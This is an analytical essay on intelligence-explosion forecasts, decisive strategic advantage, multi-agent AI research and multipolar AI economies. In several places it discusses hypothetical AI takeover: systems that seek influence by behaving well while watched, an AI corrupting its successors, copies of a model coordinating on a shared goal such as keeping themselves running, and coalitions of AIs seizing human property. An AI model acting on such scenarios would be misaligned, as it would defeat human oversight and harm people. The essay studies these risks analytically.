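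He still thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely with AI than it was during the industrial revolution. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. An AI project is smaller and easier to guard, and spying may not speed up as much as research.

Christiano objected that a project that kept its discoveries to itself would lose income and fall behind rivals that traded. But a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as search engines do, and a government can tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily. A takeover during slow growth is therefore much more plausible for a large state, or a company it backs, than for a private company working alone.

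### From capability to control

A lead on a measure of AI capability does not by itself give the leader more power than its rivals. For example, a fourfold lead in computational efficiency lets the leader get four times as much AI work from each chip, but a rival with four times as many chips could do the same amount of work.

A small group with an advantage can sometimes defeat a much larger one. Commenters in KatjaGrace's reading group discussed Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Others pointed out that the Spanish also had many local allies and carried diseases to which their opponents had no immunity. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would look for allies too, and might advise one side in a human war until it was in charge. The conquests are good evidence that conquerors don't need to outproduce everyone they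 defeat, but they don't show that better technology alone is enough.

A government could also take control of a leading AI company or project. Christiano expected AI to be better suited at first to productive work than to war, which requires soldiers, weapons and factories. He thought a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company start seizing other people's. Bostrom similarly expected states to nationalise projects on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, if they noticed in time. The decisive advantage would still exist, but the state would hold it.

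Finally, the leader has to want control. Bostrom gives several reasons why people might hold back. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of those 60 could then do the same to the other 25. Conquest also usually takes many lives and a lot of money. Bostrom argues that these reasons may not restrain an AI, which could care about resources without limit and might be so far ahead that it could disarm its rivals without bloodshed. He also says that an AI would have no fellow conspirators to fear, but this is true only if it acts as a single agent.

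The growth forecast and the takeover forecast can therefore each be true without the other. Several companies might go through an explosion within weeks of one another, and a state might gain a decisive advantage over twenty years without any feedback loop.

People can also lose control of AI without any one project pulling ahead. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how this could happen under gradual progress. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, because such systems could get high scores by behaving well while people are watching. If they came to run much of the economy, a shock such as a war or a natural disaster could make many of them fail at once, and people might never regain control. Companies that train their systems in similar ways could all produce systems with the same fault, so this risk is consistent with Christiano's view that progress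 would be spread widely. Evidence that the leading companies are evenly matched therefore doesn't rule it out.

### A break caused by expectation

Such warnings may themselves change what happens. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) proposes separating the technological singularity, a threshold in AI development such as an intelligence explosion, from a social singularity, a break in society caused by people expecting that threshold. The social singularity may come first. Von Neumann, in a remark reported by Ulam, treated the technological change and the upheaval in human affairs as a single event.

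Jedlička compares the mechanism to a bank run. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. With AI, people who expect to lose their jobs or their freedom may organise against it, while those whose income depends on it may organise to defend it. The first group might win laws that stop development, so that predicting a technological singularity would have prevented one. Or the warnings might be ignored and the technology might arrive anyway.

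Expecting a takeover could make one more or less likely. A government that feared a rival's lead might agree to international inspections, which would make the leader's gains easier to see and harder to use. But it might also nationalize its AI companies, end publication of their research and ban chip sales abroad. Those measures would stop gains from spreading and give a state with an army control of the leading system, making a decisive advantage more likely than if no one had feared one.

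Jedlička supports the idea mainly with historical comparisons, such as the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and with recent protests, including hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt AI training data. These examples show that people resist new technology, but Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. The definition also needs a clearer test. Jedlička says a social singularity must be more than a backlash or a delay and must redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, but an ordinary regulation could meet that definition if it redirected enough research. A stricter definition would require a sudden change in a specific quantity, such as the computing power companies may use for training, and evidence that people made the change because of what they expected AI to become rather than because of harm it had already done.

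## Does the idea assume a single unified AI?

Most of the claims called "the singularity" have never depended on a single unified AI. A takeover does put one decision-maker in charge, and critics often suppose that every other version does too. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, complain that for decades people have heralded "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence". They think this picture is almost certainly wrong, and they may be right.

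### What Good, Vinge and Bostrom assumed

Good's argument works just as well for a group of machines, although he wrote of a single ultraintelligent machine that "could design even better machines". If a thousand specialised machines together surpassed people at every intellectual activity, they could design a better group, because designing groups of machines is one of those activities. Having a single machine matters only for Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. A thousand machines may not all be docile, and knowing how to control one may not help with the rest.

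Evans and colleagues cite Vinge's 1993 essay for the word "singularity" and Kurzweil's 2005 book for the idea of a single mind. But Kurzweil's forecast relies on the falling cost of computing, which is the work of a whole industry. Vinge's essay fits the idea of a single mind even less well. One of its four routes to superhuman intelligence, through computer networks, starts with many machines and their users, and Vinge thought the internet might get there first.

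He also expected that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many simpler parts. By "strongly" superhuman he meant different in kind from a human mind, not just faster. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never arrive at a human insight. Such beings would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem, so the number of minds might change from one minute to the next.

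Bostrom explicitly included groups among the possible forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the reading group on his book, explains that a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster, while a collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects that work together. Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, thinks better and not just faster. A collective counts as superintelligent only if it vastly outperforms every existing mind or organisation across many general fields. Without that condition, humanity might already qualify, since a large company can do things that none of its employees could do alone.

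These forms describe ability and don't determine whether there is a singleton, which depends on who has control. A collective superintelligence could pursue one plan, or its members could work for rival governments. The table sorts the main claims by whether they require a single unified agent.

| Claim | Does it need a unitary agent? |
|---|---|
| Technology keeps speeding up | No. A whole industry can produce the progress |
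| Nobody can foresee what follows superhuman intelligence | No. There could be one such mind or many |
| AI research speeds itself up | No. Any number of systems can share the work |
| A few people use AI to seize power | No. The people make the decisions |
| People gradually lose control to AI | No. Many separate systems could have the same fault |
| An AI makes its successors serve its own goals | Yes, at least while it is doing so |
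| An AI takes over the world for itself | Yes, or many systems that follow one plan |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord raises the possibility that if AI builds the next AI, a single system whose goals conflict with people's could deliberately corrupt all its successors. This is a serious worry about self-improvement, but it is an extra claim, because the feedback loop would run equally well if every system in it were honest or if none of them had lasting goals.

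### A labour explosion

Recent growth equations track a quantity, usually computational efficiency, and contain no agent. That quantity determines how much AI labour a given stock of chips supplies. Suppose a company owns enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model, each working at the speed of a human researcher. If better software halves the computing power each copy needs, the company can run 20,000 copies, or run the same 10,000 twice as fast. Its supply of labour doubles either way, although no copy has become cleverer.

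Ord calls runaway growth of this kind a "labour explosion". He sees models of it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine the two. But he notes that these models don't explain how intelligence itself would grow.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to fill part of this gap. Because a crowd of weak researchers can't replace a brilliant one, Tadepalli divides research into separate tasks, some of which AI can't do however many copies work on them. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Tadepalli holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

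As in the clinic where nobody could automate nursing, more work on one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a little below the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the model's formula becomes fairly simple:

1/R = s²/X + (1 − s)²/H

R is the company's research capacity, s is the share of tasks that AI can do, H is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in researchers. The formula holds until s reaches X/(X + H). Beyond that point, the human researchers help with the automated tasks too, and R is X + H. The table gives R for a company with 1,000 human researchers.

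| Share of tasks AI can do | R with AI labour of 9,000 | R with AI labour of 90,000 | R with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 3,960 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 9,000 | 21,200 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 52,600 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 10 million |

When AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises capacity by a ninth, from 3,600 to 4,000, because the 1,000 people who must still do the other half are a bottleneck.

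Greater capability has a different limit. With AI labour fixed at 9,000, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50 to 90 per cent almost triples research capacity, but raising it further to 99 per cent adds nothing. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power, and the company's research capacity can never exceed that of 10,000 workers. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, the percentage rate of progress falls once the workforce stops growing.

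Efficiency removes this limit because more efficient software lets a fixed stock of chips run more workers. Tadepalli compares this to the population growth that sustains technological progress in Jones's model. Sustained acceleration therefore requires both kinds of improvement.

Tadepalli estimates from recent data that each doubling of research effort brings about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of 1. The figure for capability, measured as the most research the company could do with unlimited AI labour, is 3.45. In simulations that allow for uncertainty in the inputs, both figures are above 1 in 49 per cent of runs, and the efficiency figure is the lower of the two in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The data are poor, and the four estimates of efficiency growth used in the calculation range from about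 9 per cent a year to more than tripling each year. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

The finding that capability alone isn't enough depends on an unusual definition of capability. Tadepalli counts an AI's improvement at a task it could already do as greater efficiency, not greater capability. An AI with far better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue would appear in the model as a larger number of ordinary workers. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which other forecasters consider important. The model therefore shows that being able to do more kinds of task can't sustain an acceleration without a growing supply of labour, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from one exceptionally brilliant system.

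### Were past leaps in intelligence social?

Evans and colleagues, who all work with a Google research team, argue from history that the next leap in intelligence will not come from a single mind. They say each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a larger social unit of thought rather than a better individual brain. Primate intelligence increased with group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people build on existing knowledge without having to rediscover it, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy let groups coordinate for longer than any one member's career. A Sumerian scribe kept the grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

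They expect AI to continue the sequence. Billions of people would work with even more AI agents, in groups that form and dissolve as needed, and intelligence would grow "like a city". They also cite experiments on debate inside individual AI models and propose institutions to govern the agents.

The historical inference is weaker than it looks because it relies on a handful of cases, chosen as leaps in intelligence without a measure that would distinguish a leap from ordinary progress. The primate case also partly counts against the inference. According to the social brain hypothesis, which the paper cites, living in larger groups favoured larger brains, so individual brains improved along with the society.

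A bigger problem is that our ancestors had almost no way to make rapid progress except by organising themselves better. Nobody could redesign a human brain, educating a child took many years, and people could share thoughts only as fast as they could speak or write. AI developers can improve the organisation and the individual at the same time. Genewein and colleagues point out that more computing power can give an AI a larger working memory and faster thought, neither of which was available to the Sumerian scribe. Humans' past reliance on better organisation therefore doesn't show that the next advance in AI will come the same way.

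History does support the more modest conclusion that organisation can bring enormous gains even when the individuals stay much the same. A forecaster who considers only the abilities of the best single model may therefore miss a large part of what is coming.

An intelligence explosion could still happen even if the next leap is social. Evans and colleagues say that in a very real sense it is "already here", in AI agents that copy themselves and in people who work alongside AI. But these examples only show that AI is useful in groups. They don't show that progress in AI leads to faster progress. A system with many parts can also act as one. Evans and colleagues themselves observe that a corporation or a state, though made up of many people, can act in ways that no member fully controls.

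### AI as a set of services

A better argument against the single mind comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which divides AI research into tasks such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything. As AI takes over more of them, AI development speeds up, and if AI eventually does all of them, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI is complete. The improvement then comes from the research process as a whole, and no single system has to improve itself.

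On this account, self-modification is an inefficient way to improve. A car that learned only from its own journeys would learn slowly. A manufacturer can instead collect data from every car it has sold, train a better driving system, test it, and send it to every car. The driving system in each car doesn't need to be able to learn.

Drexler thinks the picture of a self-improving mind comes from biology. An animal exists as an individual, learns from its own experience, changes itself, lives continuously and pursues goals in the wider world. People tend to assume that an advanced AI will do all of these things, although software needn't do any of them. For example, a translation program can use deep knowledge of history and psychology to translate a page and then stop.

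Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to supply any service people ask for, including developing new services. A collection of services that can do this is not automatically a unitary agent, even if each service is perfectly rational. For example, one service might propose designs while another is rewarded for finding faults in them. There is no standard way to combine their conflicting aims into one, and a customer can consult the fault-finding service without informing the one that proposes designs.

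Drexler's account is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion requires a unitary agent, because it describes a complete feedback loop without one. It has been less accurate as a forecast. Drexler expected largely separate systems to do jobs such as translation, theorem proving and computer security, and saw no compelling value in general-purpose agents. AI companies now sell general-purpose models that do all three, and OpenAI uses agents in its own research. But people still direct that research, so the improvement still comes from the company's whole research process, as Drexler predicted.

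Drexler also concedes that developers could combine services into a unitary agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. His account shows that the world could have very capable AI without unitary agents. Whether such agents appear depends on what developers build and on what their training methods produce by accident.

### Could many copies act as one?

Defenders of the single-mind picture can reply that the services, or the members of an AI society, may all be copies of one model. Unlike people who work together, two copies can start with the same abilities, dispositions and even memories. Similar copies can also pass on what they learn directly, by sharing the adjustments that training makes to the model, whereas a person has to put a lesson into words. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working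 in parallel. They suggest that an AI society could be a huge collective of nearly identical members that cooperate extremely closely, or a varied population of specialists that compete as in a market.

This is a good reply, but copies with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) don't necessarily have the same goals. If one copy negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, their instructions put them on opposite sides. Similarly, two copies of a chess program play as hard against each other as they would against a different program.

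Training might also give a model a goal that persists whatever its instructions are. Whether copies of the model would cooperate then depends on what the goal is. If each copy's overriding goal is to keep itself running, the copies are rivals whenever there are too few chips for all of them. If the goal is to increase the amount of something in the world, such as solved mathematical problems, it doesn't matter which copy does so, and they have every reason to help one another. They would also need to coordinate, either by exchanging messages or by working out what an identical system would do in their place. Under these conditions, a million copies could carry out a takeover much as a single agent would.

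Copies of an AI system can fail together without sharing a plan. If a bank's AI approves a certain kind of forged invoice, copies of it at a thousand other banks will probably approve the same forgery. This could look like a coordinated attack, but if one bank discovered the fraud, the copies at the others would not change their behaviour to avoid being caught, the way conspirators would.

### How many AIs is that?

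People who argue about whether there would be one AI or many often count different things. Suppose company A trains a model and runs 30,000 copies of it on a single project, designing the next model. It runs another 20,000 copies for customers, each on a separate job. It also licenses the weights to company B, which runs 10,000 copies on its own chips to design a competing model.

| What is counted | Number of AIs | Question that this count helps to answer |
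|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights | 1 | Could the same flaw appear everywhere? |
| Running copies | 60,000 | How much work can AI do? |
| Tasks | 20,002 | How many different aims are the copies pursuing? |
| Owners | 2 | Who can redirect the copies or switch them off? |

All four answers are correct, and they can change independently. If A adjusts the model slightly for its customers, there are two sets of weights, though the two versions may behave almost identically. If B replaces half its copies with a model from a third company, the number of sets of weights goes up, but B still has one project and one owner.

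The number of running copies is especially unstable. As Evans and colleagues describe, an agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and then combine the results, so one agent may become fifty and then one again within an hour. Faster software could also let A do the same research with 15,000 copies at twice the speed instead of 30,000. The count would halve while the supply of labour stayed the same, which is why growth models measure total labour. But that measure ignores how the work is divided, and 30,000 copies working side by side may repeat one another's experiments more often than 15,000 faster ones.

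Vinge suggested that people might one day tell self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between the two. By this standard, A's 30,000 research copies would be one self if they constantly shared a memory, and B's copies would be another. Unlike the four counts, this standard reflects the fact that a closely linked group can respond to events as a whole. But bandwidth isn't enough, because two chess programs on the same chip can exchange data extremely fast and still be opponents.

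Which count to use depends on the claim. A forecast of how fast AI will improve needs the total research labour, and if all the copies run at the same speed, A has three times as much as B. A safety engineer looking for a common fault should start with the weights, because a flaw in A's model is probably also in B's. A claim about a takeover needs the number of independent decision-makers, which is two if the copies follow their owners' instructions but could be one if all 60,000 secretly share a goal and can coordinate. If the companies set their copies against each other, someone counting weights would have to describe the conflict as one AI fighting itself.

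## Do AI systems working together outgrow a single system?

Sixty thousand copies of a model can do more work than one copy, but that doesn't make them a self-improving group. For the group to undergo an intelligence explosion, working together would have to make it more capable, the added capability would have to help it grow or organise itself better, and this cycle would have to repeat. Experiments show that working together helps AI agents with some tasks and hinders them with others, but there is much less evidence that these gains lead to further gains.

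### Planned groups and markets

Genewein and colleagues treat groups of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of algorithm and recursive self-improvement. They compare these groups to human organisations, which divide a problem and give each part to someone suited to it. A group of agents could likewise tackle a problem too big for the working memory of any one of them.

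A central planner could run such a group. Human organisations can do this only to a limited extent, because a chief executive has time to talk to only a few people and hears from everyone else through layers of managers. An AI chief executive with enough computing power could more or less literally talk to every employee, and the employees could be copies of one model working towards the same goal.

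The alternative is a market, in which agents sell services to one another without a central plan. If one agent is especially good at checking proofs, others will pay it to check theirs, and it will get more of that work even if no agent understands the larger project.

A group of AI agents can gain from parallel work or from diversity. A hundred agents can search a hundred archives at once even if they are identical. Diversity helps when agents have different skills or make different mistakes. Suppose each agent gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and the group takes the majority answer. Three agents whose mistakes are independent get 78 per cent right, and eleven get 92 per cent. Eleven copies that all make the same mistakes still get 70 per cent. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much copies of one model, given different instructions, can gain from working together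 in this way.

### When talking uses up the time

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair has to communicate, a large group that grows tenfold needs about a hundred times as many communication links.

Suppose that each agent has 100 minutes for a project and must spend one minute coordinating with each of the other agents, to avoid repeating or undoing their work. In a group of n agents, each has 101 − n minutes left, so the group does n × (101 − n) minutes of useful work. This peaks at 2,550 minutes with 50 agents. With 100 agents, each has one minute left, and the group gets as much done as a single agent.

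A hierarchy can replace most of these conversations. Suppose every ten workers report to a manager, every ten managers report to a higher manager, and so on, with each report taking a minute. If workers still have to talk directly to 1 per cent of their colleagues, each has 99 − 0.01(n − 1) minutes left.

| Workers | Pairs of workers | Useful minutes if everyone talks to everyone | Useful minutes with a hierarchy |
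|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 910 | 989 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2,550 | 4,926 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 9,801 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | none | 89,010 |
| 4,950 | 12.2 million | none | 245,075 |
| 9,000 | 40.5 million | none | 81,090 |

The hierarchy needs about one manager for every nine workers, and it moves the peak from 50 workers to 4,950. Useful work still declines after that, because the number of remaining direct conversations grows with the number of pairs. If workers only had to talk to their manager, useful work would keep rising in proportion to group size, although each new layer of managers would add delays and lose some detail.

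Faster communication has a similar effect. If a conversation took a hundredth of a minute, about 5,000 agents could all talk to one another, without managers, before useful work began to fall. AI systems could therefore work in larger groups than people can before communication reduces their output, but communication time would still grow with group size in the same way.

A hierarchy can also reduce how much each agent has to keep track of. The software company Cursor organises its coding agents as a tree, in which planners never write code and workers never plan. Cursor suggests that agents working alone on long projects drift because they have to track both the overall goal and the current detail. This is a company's explanation of its own design rather than a controlled comparison, but it gives a reason to divide a task even when one agent could do every part.

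In the growth model of AI research, coordination costs affect λ, the returns to parallel effort, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, progress speeds up when λ is 0.9 (r = λ/β = 1.125) but slows down when λ is 0.7 (r = 0.875). How well AI researchers coordinate could therefore decide whether a software explosion happens, even if the group never achieves more than the sum of what its members could achieve separately.

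### Groups and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared groups with single agents in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of group:

- independent agents, whose answers the system combined without comparing them
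- a centralised group with a coordinator
- a decentralised group whose members debated with one another
- a hybrid with a coordinator and some direct conversation.

All the arrangements had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so the agents in a group had to split the budget that a single agent had to itself. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of group.

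| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of group was −0.3 per cent.

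Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes a few steps that depend on one another. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could have seen both at once. The group then spent much of its budget on messages.

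Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule is rough, so it is weak evidence that groups become less useful as models improve, which would count against the multi-agent route. A decentralised group still did better on the office tasks, where the single agent was well above 45 per cent, and a centralised group did much worse on the command-line tasks, where the single agent was well below it. The statistical effect behind the rule also became uncertain when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. And once a model does well on one set of tasks, it can move on to harder ones, where a group may help again.

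The researchers also varied the size of the group, running two Google models in groups of up to nine agents. The weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger one peaked earlier. In the main experiments, the number of turns T, or rounds of reasoning and response, roughly followed

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

In a large group, doubling the number of agents would therefore multiply the turns by about 3.3, less than the fourfold rise in the number of pairs. The formula gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but these are extrapolations. The number of turns also depends heavily on how the group is organised. With three agents, an independent group averaged 11 turns and a decentralised one 26. The researchers infer a hard limit of three or four agents on a fixed budget, but this is difficult to reconcile with their own finding that one model did best with seven.

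The study's finding that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times is easy to misread. The figure is an estimate of the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

Mixing different models in a team did not help much either. Across 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while the decentralised ones scored 2 points higher.

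The fixed budget makes this a fair test of organisation, but developers taking the multi-agent route would add computing power along with agents. The results are good evidence that dividing a fixed amount of reasoning among more agents often wastes it, but weak evidence about thousands of agents that each have plenty of computing power, especially since the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Success rates also don't measure speed. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Ord, Tomašev and others on how adding agents finishes a job sooner but raises the total cost. If ten agents take one day to do a job that would take one agent five days, they use twice as much computing power but finish four days earlier. Such a group would look wasteful in a test with a fixed budget, but it could shorten the generation time of AI research.

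### Debates inside a single model

Evans and colleagues, who expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, also appeal to what happens inside individual models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models, then used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in their written reasoning.

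The reasoning models generated questions and answered them, switched perspective and reconciled conflicting views much more often than ordinary models. Question-and-answer sequences were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of an ordinary model with the same base, after allowing for length. This is only a correlation. Training could make a model both better at reasoning and more conversational without one causing the other.

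To test causation, the researchers intervened in a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. This raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing the pattern the other way lowered it to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening a random conversational pattern helped only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the improvement was specific to the chosen pattern.

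Strengthening the conversational style also made the model check its answers more often, and the checking might matter more than the style. In the study's statistical analysis, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the effect, but the analysis relies on another model's count of how often these habits occurred.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the conversational style itself helps. Kim, Lai and colleagues first trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then rewarded them mainly for right answers. After 40 steps of rewards, one model was right about 38 per cent of the time if it had started with dialogues and 28 per cent if it had started with monologues. Another model reached 40 per cent with dialogues and 18 per cent with monologues after 150 steps. However, a version of the first model that had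 seen neither eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so dialogue sped up learning without raising final accuracy. The version that had seen neither also developed conversational habits, although nobody had rewarded them.

The experiments do not establish Evans and colleagues' claim that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1 on hard problems. The causal tests used much smaller models and mostly a single arithmetic game.

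The voices in a model's reasoning are also weak evidence about separate agents, because they draw on the same knowledge and each can use everything the others have written, so no information is lost in messages between them. But they take turns instead of working in parallel, so they lack a group's speed. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no side on whether such reasoning is a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion. If a single model can get much of the benefit of a debate, companies have less reason to pay for several agents to debate each other.

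### Gains that pay for further gains

A collective intelligence explosion requires gains that compound. Genewein and colleagues distinguish enlarging a group once from repeatedly reinvesting the resources that specialisation saves. They give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food. Division of labour freed some people from producing food, and their work could then make others more productive, which freed still more people to specialise.

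Suppose a group has enough computing power for 1,000 agents, and specialisation cuts the computing needed for each task by 20 per cent. The group can then do the work of 1,250 of the original agents. If its greater output allows new specialities that save another 20 per cent, and this happens ten times in all, the group can do the work of about 9,300. If each saving is instead half as large as the last, the group will never do the work of more than about 1,540. Even steady savings of 20 per cent produce only exponential growth unless each round of savings takes less time than the one before.

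A convincing case would be a group of AI systems that reorganised itself many times with the same underlying model and chips, and whose percentage gains came faster and faster. If the model or chips also improved, they might be the real cause of the gains. The 81 per cent gain in financial analysis does not qualify, because it was a single gain, it came mostly from parallel work, and nobody used it to improve the group further.

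AI may have less to gain from specialisation than people do. People specialise partly because training takes years, whereas a general-purpose model can switch from law to chemistry when given new instructions. Genewein and colleagues observe that the specialists in today's groups of AI systems are often one general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. They leave open whether this will change. It might if small models trained for single jobs became much cheaper to run than a large general one.

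Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a market with some of the ingredients of compounding. The agents are all the same language model, each with its own instructions and a fixed bid. At each step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward its action earns.

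Suppose a planner bids 2, then an executor bids 5, solves the problem and receives a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 and receives the executor's 5, so it gains 3. The executor gains 5, the reward minus its bid. An agent can therefore earn money by doing work that helps a later agent solve the problem. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and revised versions replace the bankrupt ones.

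A market of agents limited to short answers started at 15.9 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and reached 57.0 per cent in its best run, but its average across runs was 43.9 per cent. A single agent using the same model without that limit scored 51.9 per cent. The market outscored the single agent at financial research, averaging 52.5 per cent against 45. Without auctions the market still averaged 48 per cent, but without revised versions of failed agents it averaged only 26. This suggests that trial and error with the instructions mattered more than the auctions.

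Specialisation was an advantage in this market. When Qi and colleagues added a generalist that could use every tool, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to one agent, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight members.

Each generation of instructions builds on the one before, so these gains do not come only from working in parallel. But the underlying model never changed, and the researchers capped the number of agents, so success could not lead to a larger group or more computing power. The score on the financial tasks started at 45 per cent, dipped, and reached 60 per cent after 30 training tasks. This record is too short and uneven to show whether the gains were speeding up.

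## Would many AI systems stay separate, and who would hold power?

If advances spread so widely that no AI system, company or state gains a decisive advantage, several powers of comparable strength would coexist. Bostrom calls this a multipolar scenario. It could arise by itself, or people could aim for it because they consider it safer. Knowing how fast AI improves does little to help us predict how the systems in such a world would treat one another or people.

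### Cheap copies and human wages

Bostrom's main economic prediction is that competition will push wages down to the cost of running an AI, which is less than a human needs to live on, because software is so easy to copy. Suppose that an AI worker costs $2 an hour to run and its work sells for $20. Its owner can make another $18 an hour by starting a second copy, and so can anyone else with a similar model. Owners keep adding copies until the work sells for about $2. A person who does the same work then earns about $2 an hour too, even if food and rent cost $8 for every hour worked.

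Running costs are also falling. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $20 today would cost two cents in five years. The price would fall more slowly if demand for chips outran supply, because chip owners could charge higher rents.

In a passage quoted in *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*, Bostrom suggests that people may stay competitive only where customers prefer work done by people, as some now do with handcrafted goods. Even if wages fell, people who own land or shares could grow rich as output rises. But they would then depend on their property, and on whether far more capable AIs respected their ownership of it.

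Bostrom also thought that the members of a multipolar world might later agree to form a singleton, for example to end wars and arms races.

### Would the law protect people?

Hanson thinks people could live comfortably off their property. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell and needn't share their new neighbours' values, but they need those neighbours to obey the law. Hanson thinks this depends on the robots using the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with people. Rival robots would then have their own reasons to maintain it.

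Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that such rights could restrain even an AI that cares only about making paperclips. The AI could try to seize the world and turn it into paperclips, or it could work, invest and buy them. If there are many AIs and none can win a revolution alone, working would probably get it more paperclips.

The argument is weaker against a coalition. Suppose the AI owns 1 per cent of the world's wealth and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seizing everything by itself. Rebellion would bring it 0.1 per cent on average, so it does better by obeying the law. But if fifty such AIs could rebel together with a 90 per cent chance of success and share everything equally, each would get 1.8 per cent on average, which is more than the 1 per cent it already owns.

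In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that even a coalition of AIs might not seize people's assets, because doing so could disrupt the capital markets on which the AIs' own wealth depends. This would protect people even if AIs had no use for human labour.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, replies that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't think the farmer is a thief. Similarly, an AI might not be alarmed by another AI that robbed people.

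The safety of people's property depends largely on how easily AIs could separate it from their own. If an AI and a human pension fund hold shares in the same companies, an attack on the fund might make every shareholder nervous. But if AIs could agree to cancel only human holdings, and trusted one another to stop there, markets might hardly react.

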